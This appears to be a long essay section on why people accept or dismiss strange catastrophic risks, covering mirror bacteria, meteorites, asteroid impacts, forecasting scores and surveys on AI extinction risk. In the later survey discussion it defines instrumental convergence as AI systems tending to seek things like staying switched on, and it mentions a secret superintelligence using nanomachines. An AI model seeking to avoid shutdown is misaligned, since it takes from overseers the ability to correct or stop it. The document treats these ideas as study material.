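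The shorter chain of argument seems to best explain why the experts changed their minds. An immunologist already knew how immune cells detect invaders and only had to ask what would happen if the invader's molecules were reversed. An ecologist could reason the same way about predators. Each needed only one or two new steps in their own field and could trust colleagues for the rest. Hand and Glass both began with disbelief and gave it up when somebody took them through the argument, as one would expect if inferential distance had been the obstacle. Specialists have no such short argument for nanomachines. A chemist who follows the argument carefully reaches real disputes about whether the machine could work, so a patient explanation may increase the chemist's doubts.

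The messengers' fame can't explain those early conversions, because the people who first raised the alarm in 2019 and 2022 were staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and a single biologist. Open Philanthropy also has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has done much to promote concern about AI, so the warning came partly from people whom critics of AI risk tend to distrust. The messenger probably mattered much more to journalists and officials, who couldn't check the immunology themselves. Scientists who ask others not to build something they had hoped to build are especially credible, because they are arguing against their own interests. The opposite happened with nanotechnology, when Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, became its best-known critic.

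Officials may have agreed so quickly because they had little to give up by promising not to fund mirror bacteria. Drew Endy, one of the co-authors, told Stanford (2024) that an attempt to build a mirror cell would cost about $500 million and that nobody had yet organized one. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organization, says that creating mirror life "offers no practical benefit". Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without it. Even if a funder thought there was only a 1% chance that mirror bacteria would kill a billion people, the expected toll would be 10 million deaths, which easily outweighs a small benefit. Support for a ban is therefore weak evidence that the supporters think the disaster is likely. Ellington, for example, could rank the danger 382nd and still agree that nobody should build mirror bacteria.

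The dispute over mirror ribosomes also suggests that scientists are less willing to accept a warning when following it would mean giving up useful work. Mirror ribosomes would build mirror proteins, and might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemists can now. Adamala and Zhu agree about mirror bacteria, but Adamala and others want researchers to stop before making mirror ribosomes, while Zhu thinks they are worth developing. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that people react more harshly to a strange claim when it threatens their plans. But Zhu works on mirror ribosomes and so is well placed to know how close they are to a living organism, and may be right that they are a long way from one.

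One case can't show how much each of the four differences contributed, because all of them favored mirror bacteria. Comparing 1992 with 2024 helps a little, since the living model was the same in both years. But by 2024 the technology had advanced, a long report existed and eminent scientists had signed it. Researchers could separate some of these effects by giving people the same description of mirror bacteria and varying only who signs it, or whether the signers ask for a ban on mirror bacteria or on all mirror-image drugs. They would also need to ask people how likely they think the disaster is, not only whether they support the ban.

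## Asteroid impacts and the record of ideas once called absurd

Governments now routinely plan for asteroid impacts, but people took about two centuries to accept the danger. In the 1790s most European scholars denied that stones fell from the sky. In early 2025, when an asteroid briefly had a 3% chance of hitting the Earth, space agencies followed a procedure they had agreed on in advance. In between, people changed their minds in several steps, each prompted by physical evidence, calculation or an event that people could see. A success story like this can mislead, because few people write histories of ideas that seemed absurd and turned out to be wrong.

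### Stones from the sky

In 1794 Ernst Chladni, a German physicist known for his work on sound, published a book arguing that lumps of stone and iron fall from space and become fireballs on the way down. Marvin (2007), in *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*, describes how Chladni spent three weeks in a library collecting reports of fireballs and of 18 falls. Chladni, who had trained as a lawyer, decided that the witnesses were telling the truth because their stories agreed so well across countries and centuries.

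Other scholars had reasons to doubt him. Aristotle and Newton had both taught that no small bodies exist beyond the Moon, which left no source for the stones. Folk tradition also included rains of blood, milk and flesh, and "thunderstones" that naturalists had since identified as fossils, sharks' teeth and prehistoric axes, so anyone who dismissed all such stories would have been right about most of them.

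Andreas Stütz, who helped run the imperial natural history collection in Vienna, had a 71-pound lump of iron and sworn statements from seven people about its fall from the sky in Croatia in 1751. He thought something real had happened, since the witnesses had no reason to agree on a lie. But he called the fall a fairy tale, said it would be "unpardonable" for a modern person to believe it, and suggested that lightning had turned iron ore into metal.

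Chemical evidence was more persuasive than eyewitness testimony. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard published analyses of four stones that had reportedly fallen in Italy, England, Bohemia and India. They closely resembled one another and differed from any known rock in the Earth's crust. Their metal grains contained nickel, as did several lumps of iron found on the ground. People who distrusted the witnesses could check this for themselves. Jean Saint-Amans, a French naturalist, had received a stone from a reported fall in 1790 and forgotten about it. When he read a description of the others, he ran to his cabinet and found that his own matched. Another Frenchman, Eugène Patrin, wrote 17 pages attacking Howard's work but conceded everything about six months later, adding that falling stones supported his own, mistaken theory of volcanoes.

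On April 26, 1803, nearly 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot investigated and found that nobody there had owned such stones before the explosion, and that the local mines and ironworks produced nothing like them. According to Marvin, Howard's results had already convinced some of the leading scientists that stones fall from the sky, and L'Aigle convinced the rest. Many of them still thought the stones formed in the atmosphere or came from volcanoes on the Moon, and those theories lasted until about 1860. In the simpler popular version, which Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* repeats, hardly anyone thought meteorites came from space before L'Aigle and nearly everyone did afterwards.

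### A crater for the dinosaurs

The idea that an impact killed the dinosaurs was also neglected for a long time. M. W. de Laubenfels proposed it in 1956, but Smit (2012), in *A Flashback on the Dawn of the Meteorite Impact/Extinction Theory*, recalls that the early versions came "without a scrap of evidence". Archibald (2012), in *Dinosaur Extinction*, reproduces a list of about 66 competing theories, some of them jokes, including that the dinosaurs died of hay fever or constipation, went mad, or starved because caterpillars had eaten all the plants. A person in 1970 who considered all 66 equally well supported, and assumed that only one could be right, would have given an impact a chance of about 1.5% without needing to find the idea absurd.

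In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists reported that clay from the time of the dinosaurs' extinction was rich in iridium, a metal rare on the Earth's surface but more common in asteroids. Geologists were used to explaining the past by slow changes, and many disliked the idea that an asteroid had caused the extinction. Paul Renne, then a student at Berkeley, told Choi, in *Chicxulub Asteroid Impact* (2013), that he had thought it "really far out and nonsense". According to *Science observed*, an account of the debate, scientists were generally cool to the idea at first, yet research teams formed almost overnight to test it.

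In 1991 researchers linked a buried crater in Mexico, about 180 kilometers wide, to the time of the extinction. According to Walter Alvarez, this convinced most geologists that an impact had been involved. Scientists still disagreed about whether it was the whole cause. Brysse (2003), in *'Off-Limits to No One'*, found that most specialists in fossil vertebrates accepted that the impact happened but rejected it as the sole explanation, and argued that other scientists had ignored their reasons. Renne later led work that dated the impact and the extinction to within 33,000 years of each other.

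### The giggle factor

People were slow to conclude that if an asteroid had hit the Earth once, another could. In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, Chapman (1998) recounts how he and David Morrison, both planetary scientists, submitted a summary about the danger to a 1988 conference on mass extinctions. The conference at first rejected it, partly because its organizers feared that talk of a modern danger would distort the discussion. The two men appealed and got space for a poster. *Science* later declined to send their paper to reviewers, and *Nature* published it in 1994. When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroids, columnists made fun of him, a reaction Chapman calls the "giggle factor".

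Their case rested mostly on a calculation. In *The Impact Hazard*, Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993) defined a global catastrophe as one that kills more than a quarter of humanity, mainly by filling the upper atmosphere with dust and ruining harvests. They estimated that an impact large enough to do this happens about once in 500,000 years. A quarter of the 5.5 billion people then alive was about 1.4 billion, which works out to a long-run average of at least 2,700 deaths a year, although nearly every year would have none. The estimate was rough because the impact energy required was uncertain by at least a factor of ten. In *Beware bolts from the blue*, Ball reported a comparison that newspapers liked, that a person is as likely to die from an impact as in a plane crash.

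Congress had already accepted a simpler version of the argument. In 1990 a House committee told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and deflect them, reasoning that a large impact was extremely unlikely but would have enormous consequences. NASA was less interested. It printed very few copies of the resulting reports and issued no press releases. One senior official saw the subject as competition for the basic research he preferred.

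Some of the ridicule was also about the scientists' motives. In 1992 weapons scientists, including Edward Teller, met at Los Alamos to discuss ways of stopping asteroids. Several wanted to use missile-defense technology against small objects that Chapman says would burn up harmlessly. The organizers kept reporters out. With the Cold War over, journalists suspected that the scientists were looking for a new enemy. Suspicion about motives is a better reason to doubt a claim than its strangeness, but it isn't evidence of how often asteroids hit the Earth.

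Ordinary people may have laughed at the danger less than columnists did. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who had studied nuclear power and other hazards, and a colleague gave 200 students in Oregon seven pages of news articles about impacts and then surveyed them. Only about a quarter had already heard of the danger. The students ranked it 14th of 24 hazards, above floods and air travel, and mostly found the scientists credible. But a third did not believe the estimate of one impact every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years because they thought nobody could predict so far ahead, mistaking an average rate for a prediction.

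### Jupiter and the survey

In July 1994 the fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter and left black marks as large as the Earth, which people could see through small telescopes. In Chapman's view, this led the public to see an impact on Earth as a real possibility rather than a theoretical curiosity. Before the last fragment hit, Congress had asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids.

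The collision shouldn't have changed anyone's estimate much. Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times as often as the Earth, and astronomers already knew that comets hit planets. The collision did provide new evidence about how much damage an impact does, but mostly it gave people an example they could picture, at a safe distance, of something they had only read about. They moved toward the correct belief, probably more because of availability than evidence.

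The effect also faded. When the plan reached Congress in August 1995, NASA recommended against starting the survey because of its budget, and Congress held no hearings. Interest returned in 1998, with a false alarm about an asteroid called 1997 XF11 and two popular films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of potentially hazardous asteroids more than a kilometer wide within ten years. By then the subject was respectable enough for the British government to set up a task force on it. *Impact lethality and risks in today's world* describes the threat as "once the purview of science fiction" and now widely accepted.

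Chapman (2004), in *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*, reported that astronomers had found well over half of the estimated 1,100 asteroids of that size. NASA announced in 2011 that it had found 90% of them, and by then Congress had told it to look for much smaller ones. The survey also reduced the estimated danger, because astronomers can rule out each asteroid that they track and find harmless, but nobody can survey future technologies this way.

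### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile first observed asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. It was about 60 meters wide, large enough to destroy a city but far too small to threaten humanity. In late January 2025, its chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 rose above 1%, the level at which an international group of observatories had agreed to issue a warning. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) reports that the chance peaked at 3.1% on February 18 and was down to 0.004% by February 23. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* gives the agency's own peak estimate as 2.8%.

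Astronomers expect the estimated chance of an asteroid impact to rise before it drops to almost nothing, though this can look like a mistake to a casual reader. Suppose an asteroid's possible positions on a certain date form a line 100 Earth-widths long that includes the Earth. If all the positions are equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 33 widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. Further observations usually shorten the line until it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing. NASA noted in *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), while the chance was still rising, that this had happened with many earlier objects.

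The 1998 alarm had gone much worse. Astronomers announced a small chance that a mile-wide asteroid would hit Earth in 2028, the news made headlines around the world, and an embarrassing correction followed the next day. In 2025, three centers calculated the probability separately, and the warning network had already decided whom to tell and when. Richard Binzel, who devised the scale astronomers use to rate such threats, expects many more such alerts, which he told Space.com (*'That's impact probability zero folks!'*, 2025) would be "not particularly newsworthy". The International Asteroid Warning Network's *2024 YR4* reports that observations in early 2026 also ruled out a collision with the Moon.

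### Moonshine, polywater and perpetual motion

People who defend a strange idea often cite others that were once called absurd, such as meteorites and nuclear power. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, was annoyed by it, and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A working reactor followed in December 1942.

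Rutherford was right about the method he knew, which was to fire particles at atoms. Most of the particles missed, and the method used far more energy than it released. But he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a different method. He understood the subject better than almost anyone, so his error is also a reason not to rely on a single expert's sense of what is absurd.

Nuclear physics also provides examples of ideas that serious people believed but that failed. The United States spent about a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft and canceled the program in 1961 without flying a plane on nuclear power. In 1954 the head of its Atomic Energy Commission suggested that people's children would have electricity too cheap to meter. Drexler's and Yudkowsky's missed dates for nanotechnology are similar examples from another field.

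Polywater is a closer parallel to grey goo. In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported a thick, stable form of water that seemed to appear in very narrow tubes, and laboratories in several countries studied it. In 1969 a scientist warned in *Nature* that if polywater got loose it might convert ordinary water into more of itself, and called it the most dangerous material on Earth. Within a few years researchers had shown that it was ordinary water with impurities. People arguing about whether to take strange dangers seriously hardly ever mention polywater or similar false alarms.

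The French Academy of Sciences dismissed two unlikely ideas in the same period, and was right about only one. In 1775 it announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and in 250 years it has not missed a single discovery because of this rule. Marvin recounts that the Academy's chemists also examined a stone that people said they had seen fall in 1768, and decided that it was an ordinary rock struck by lightning. A perpetual motion machine would have contradicted everything the academicians knew about how machines behave, while a falling stone contradicted only a belief that space was empty, which nobody had been able to check.

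### What old forecasts show

Yudkowsky claimed that "absurd" has been a worse forecast than "I don't know". He relied on absurd-sounding things that later happened, which are the wrong sample, as a commenter objected. The commenter remembered a list of predictions from 1900, about half of which had turned out right or nearly right, and concluded that surface plausibility was a better guide than Yudkowsky allowed.

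In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list for a 2002 paper, and fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct. How often bold predictions come true therefore depends a lot on the field, and someone who judged all technology by the progress of computers would expect too much.

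Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that the record of futurists seemed fine. He had commissioned a review of predictions by three science fiction writers. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right roughly half the time, and Robert Heinlein did much worse. That same year, the programmer Dan Luu graded a different group of futurists more strictly and found that most had done very badly. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at about 7%. Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly about whom to include and partly about how much credit a vague prediction deserves.

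Carie Mullins's 2018 study, which Open Philanthropy also commissioned, looked at forecasts made at least ten years ahead. It ran into another problem because past forecasters rarely gave probabilities. If someone wrote that something "will" happen and it didn't, a grader can mark the forecast wrong but can't tell whether the writer was 60% or 99% sure.

This evidence doesn't test Yudkowsky's claim directly, because the forecasters chose things they expected to happen and nobody recorded which predictions audiences laughed at. A proper test would need a list of claims that people called absurd at the time, including the dull and forgotten ones. But if even the predictions futurists believed in came true somewhere between 7% and half of the time, the ones everybody else called absurd probably did worse on average. Whether that makes "absurd" a poor forecast depends on the method used to score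 forecasts.

### Scoring "absurd" against "I don't know"

The logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, penalizes forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, "I don't know" can mean 50%. With logarithms to base 2, a forecast of 50% is penalized one point whether the claim is true or false. For a forecast of 1%, the penalty is about 0.0145 points if the claim is false and 6.64 points if it is true.

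Suppose a skeptic gives 1% to every claim that sounds absurd, and a share x of them come true. The skeptic's average penalty is 6.64x + 0.0145(1 − x), which exceeds one point only if x is more than about 15%. If the skeptic gives 0.1% instead, each claim that comes true adds 9.97 points and each false one adds almost nothing, so the threshold falls to about 10%. The table shows the total penalty over 100 claims, where lower is better. The last column is for someone who knows how many claims will come true, but not which.

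| Claims that come true | Always say 50% | Always say 1% | Always say 0.1% | Say the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 in 100 | 100 | 35 | 50 | 29 |
| 10 in 100 | 100 | 68 | 100 | 47 |
| 15 in 100 | 100 | 101 | 150 | 61 |

Yudkowsky's claim therefore requires absurd ideas to come true fairly often. If only 7% do, the same share of Kurzweil's predictions that Luu judged correct, a skeptic who always says 1% will score much better than someone who always says 50%. The claim needs fewer than six failures like the rains of blood for every success like L'Aigle.

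"I don't know" also does not always mean 50%. A person who has no idea which of 66 theories explains the dinosaurs' extinction might give each about 1.5%. The figure depends on how the person divides up the possibilities, so answering "I don't know" can be nearly as dismissive as calling a theory absurd.

Beating 50% is easy, however, and a skeptic can do it while being badly overconfident. In the second row, 5 of the 100 claims come true. The person who always said 0.1% has half the penalty of the person who said 50%, but the claims came true fifty times as often as that person predicted. Another of Yudkowsky's commenters made a similar point about a skeptic who says 1% when the true rate is 10%. Suppose nine of ten claims are false. Compared with someone who says 10% throughout, the skeptic gives 1.1 times the probability to each false claim being false, or about 2.4 times for all nine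 together, but only a tenth of the probability to the true claim. Overall, the person who says 10% gives the actual results about four times the probability that the skeptic does.

The score also counts every claim equally, whether it concerns a new kind of telephone or the end of civilization. A person who assigns a 0.1% probability to every strange claim can have a respectable average and still be wrong about the one that mattered most. The asteroid network issues a warning when the chance of an impact passes 1%. If 5% of the dangers that people dismiss as absurd are real, a typical one has a 5% chance of being real, which is five times that threshold.

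## What surveys, forecasts and briefings show about belief

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported that people at a conference on catastrophic risks in Oxford that July thought nanotechnology weapons more likely than an engineered pandemic to cause human extinction before 2100. Their median guesses were 5% for nanotechnology weapons and 2% for an engineered pandemic. By 2020, nanotechnology no longer had its own entry in one of the best-known lists of such risks. One of the pollsters whose work is described below offered the public zombies as an answer, but none offered nanotechnology.

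### The conference in Oxford

Sandberg and Bostrom asked about disasters of three sizes. These were some of the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
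| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Participants thought an engineered pandemic slightly more likely than nanotechnology weapons to kill a million people. They thought the two equally likely to kill a billion, and the weapons more likely to cause extinction. We would expect this if the hardest step in extinction by pandemic is the last one, from a terrible pandemic to no survivors. The wording may exaggerate the difference, because participants were asked about all deaths from nanotechnology weapons but only about deaths from the worst single pandemic. They rated a nanotechnology accident, the scenario on the list closest to grey goo, ten times less likely than the weapons to cause extinction. Phoenix and Drexler had also worried more about weapons than about accidents.

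Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They did not report how many people answered, and they left out blank answers, although some blanks may have meant zero. Leaving out blanks could matter most for the strangest hazards. Suppose nine people answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 20%, and four others leave the question blank because they find the idea ridiculous. The median of the nine answers is 5%, but if the four blanks count as zeros, it falls to 2%.

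The participants had also chosen to attend a conference about global catastrophes, so they were probably more worried than most scientists. Still, not everyone found nanotechnology weapons absurd. In this group, which had heard the arguments, the typical respondent found them at least as believable as a man-made plague.

### How nanotechnology left the lists

Aird (2020) collected published estimates of this kind in a public database. In one of the reports it includes, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong (2015) gave nanotechnology a 0.01% chance of killing everyone or permanently ending civilization within a century. The database lists their estimate for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, but a later comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, lists their estimate for biological risk as 0.01%. By either figure, they rated nanotechnology as at least as likely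 a danger.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120, which includes a permanent collapse or dystopia as well as extinction. He gave unaligned AI about 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics about 1 in 30. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* explains that he put nanotechnology in a group of "other" man-made risks, together with dystopias, aliens, radical scientific experiments and microbes brought back from other planets. He gave the whole group about 1 in 50, so the risk he assigned to nanotechnology alone must be lower. But Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which is a larger difference than the one between 1 in 30 and 1 in 50.

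In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a large forecasting tournament on existential risks. It asked about three man-made dangers (AI, nuclear weapons and biology) but not about nanotechnology.

Few people have publicly explained why attention moved away from nanotechnology. In *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Aird, posting as MichaelA (2020), observed that nanotechnology had been one of the most prominent existential risks until about 2010 and that there had been little discussion of the reasons for the shift. ("Atomically precise manufacturing" is a newer name for roughly what Drexler had proposed.) When Bouchard (2023) asked the same question in a forum post, *Why won’t nanotech kill us all?*, titotal replied that research had stalled in about 2010. Another reader said that progress had been much slower than people who feared nanotechnology had expected.

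*Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), an investigation by the funder Open Philanthropy, found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was possible even in principle. Drexler and Phoenix thought a version advanced enough to be dangerous might arrive within a decade, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three specialists interviewed thought it was further away. The interviewees also thought the technology would be very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless somebody developed it in a secret crash program. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* adds that low investment in the technology makes the problem less urgent.

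These are sensible reasons for a funder or researcher to work on something else first, and they don't depend on the machines sounding absurd. They are weaker reasons to dismiss the AI scenario, because a superintelligence working in secret is close to the exception the interviewees made.

The lists also come from different people, so they don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Some people may now include the risk from nanotechnology in their estimates for AI. MichaelA noticed that nanotechnology was still prominent in discussions that Yudkowsky's institute published in late 2021, but as a tool that an AI might use. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity may be thinking of nanomachines, a plague, or no particular method, and the lists don't distinguish between these.

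### Experts and superforecasters

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The institute had recruited experts partly through organizations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

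The answers about disease show where the two groups disagreed. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports their median estimates for an engineered pathogen:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biology experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.8% | 3% |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts thought a catastrophe was about four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but they thought extinction was a hundred times as likely. So most of the disagreement was about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone. Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe is crude, but it suggests that the superforecasters expected about one such catastrophe in 80 to end in extinction and the experts about one in three.

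The expert figures come from only 14 participants classed as biology experts. Eight were graduate students, and only seven of the 14 completed the final survey. Williams warns against treating them as representative of the field. After spending months on these questions, both the superforecasters and the full group of experts thought biology less likely to cause extinction than AI or nuclear weapons.

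Accuracy on short-range questions has not shown whether superforecasters or experts are more trustworthy on long-term risk. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers and reports almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. It reached that level in July 2025. But participants also expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not skeptical of every new technology.

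### What the public chooses from a list

In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American adults to choose up to three causes most likely to bring about human extinction. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, had asked 1,452 British people to write down three such causes in their own words, and compared the answers with those from an earlier YouGov poll that used a list.

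| Cause | American list, 2025 | British list, 2023 | British, own words, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 34% | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroid (or other cosmic event) | 22% | 20% | 25% |
| AI or robots | 16% | 17% | 9% |

The American list also included a religious apocalypse (12%), the bees dying out (11%), zombies (3%) and an alien invasion (2%), but not nanotechnology. Elsey and Moss sorted the written answers into about twenty categories, none of which was nanotechnology, so any mention of it would probably have gone under general technology. The 2004 American survey of nanotechnology included self-replicating robots as a possible answer, but the question was which risk was most important to avoid, not what might cause extinction.

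The results for pandemics are hard to apply to the AI stories. Someone who expects an AI to release a virus could choose "pandemic", "AI" or both, and someone who chooses "pandemic" may be thinking of a natural one. The polls therefore show that many people can imagine a disease ending humanity, but not how many believe an AI could end it by releasing a virus.

In all three columns, more people named an asteroid than AI, which suggests that people aren't simply choosing the most likely dangers. Ord puts the risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million over the next century, 100,000 times lower than his estimate for AI. That AI estimate is very uncertain, but astronomers have tracked nearly all the largest asteroids. People have probably seen more films and museum exhibits about asteroid impacts than about anything else that has caused a mass extinction.

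People were about half as likely to name AI when they had to think of causes themselves instead of choosing from a list, although they named most other causes more often. Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations. AI may not occur to people until somebody mentions it, or they may think of it and leave it out because they fear looking silly. In the second case, absurdity would directly affect what people are willing to say, and a list would reduce that effect by showing that AI is an acceptable answer. If either explanation is right, it should apply even more strongly to nanomachines.

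### How the question changes the answer

Naming a cause can also increase concern. In an April 2023 poll of 1,000 Americans, YouGov first asked how concerned they were about the end of the human race, without mentioning a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine possible causes, and concern rose to 66% for nuclear weapons, 53% for a pandemic and 46% for AI, even though anyone worried about extinction by nuclear weapons should also be worried about extinction in general. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy. The result also resembles the unpacking effects that Tversky and Koehler studied, though concern is not a probability, and people may become more concerned because a named danger is more vivid.

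A quarter of the same sample were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. If a pollster added nanomachines to the list and found a similar figure, it would be hard to tell whether people believed in the machines or were just responding to the question.

Asking for numbers doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier American survey that Elsey and Moss describe, the median person gave AI about a 15% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but the most common answer was about 1%. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that, in its survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the staff. Participants in the tournament probably had firmer opinions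 and more practice with small numbers, but nobody had tested whether asking for odds would lower their estimates too.

### Belief without much concern

Many people agree that AI could end humanity but give it little thought. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

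This could mean that voters think extinction is far away, that they think politicians can't prevent it, or that they are agreeing with a statement they have never really considered. The danger may also not feel real to them, as Carlsmith said it did not to him even when he followed the arguments. Jain and his colleagues favored a similar explanation, that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. If they are right, asking people what they believe will miss much of what they mean by "science fiction", because a person can give a high probability to something that still feels unreal.

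Using AI may make the danger seem more real. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%, so the users weren't just more anxious about everything. But adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI, and age may explain some of the difference between users and nonusers.

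The Argument finished its poll before the AI agent incidents of July 2026, and before the subject reached a much larger audience that September. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, got more than 110 million views. A senior colleague then wrote that he thought the chance of human extinction within ten years was above 10%. Many more people have therefore heard specialists say such things, but view counts don't measure how many believed them. The 27% is best read as a baseline for measuring what changed over those months.

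### Whether explanation changes minds

If inferential distance keeps people from believing in these scenarios, those who know the arguments should be more worried, and explaining the arguments should make others more worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested both predictions on 111 AI experts. Field asked them how well they knew AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, like staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

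Respondents who knew the term were somewhat less likely to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Even this may not be due to understanding. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and were far more worried than everyone else. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. This small group could produce much of the correlation, and its members may have learned the terms because they were already worried. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

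Field also gave each expert one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three came from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, and Bill Joy's essay about self-copying technologies. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. None of the passages clearly changed opinions, but only about 22 people read each one, out of the 87 who reached the last part of the survey, so the study could have missed a modest effect. When Field asked what was implausible in the reading, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which suggests that a story can put off some specialists.

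A longer explanation seemed to have a larger effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book event for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

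Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

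Inferential distance predicts this pattern, because the people with the most steps still to learn moved the most. But newcomers may also just have weaker opinions that are easier to move in any direction. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. If a similar audience heard an equally good skeptic and the newcomers lowered their estimates by as much, the Harvard result would show that newcomers are easy to persuade, not that missing steps had held them back.

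The answers before the event are harder to reconcile with inferential distance, because newcomers should have been more skeptical but gave about the same estimates as everyone else. This may be because people who found the idea ridiculous did not attend. The audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range before anyone spoke, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The event therefore shows that an explanation can make an interested audience more worried, but it provides almost no evidence about people who would call the whole subject science fiction.

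The forecasting tournament was closer to a test of that, because many of its participants were skeptics and it offered them money for persuading others. After months of argument, few had changed their minds. In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format, describing hastily written notes, slow replies and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out. But another commenter quoted a finding that those most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run questions. If so, the skeptics drew different conclusions from similar expectations about the next few years, and a longer list of facts might not have moved them.

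Kahan's experiment on nanotechnology gives another reason for caution, because his participants disagreed more after reading the same two paragraphs. Together, these studies suggest that explanation works best on people who are curious and have not yet taken a side.

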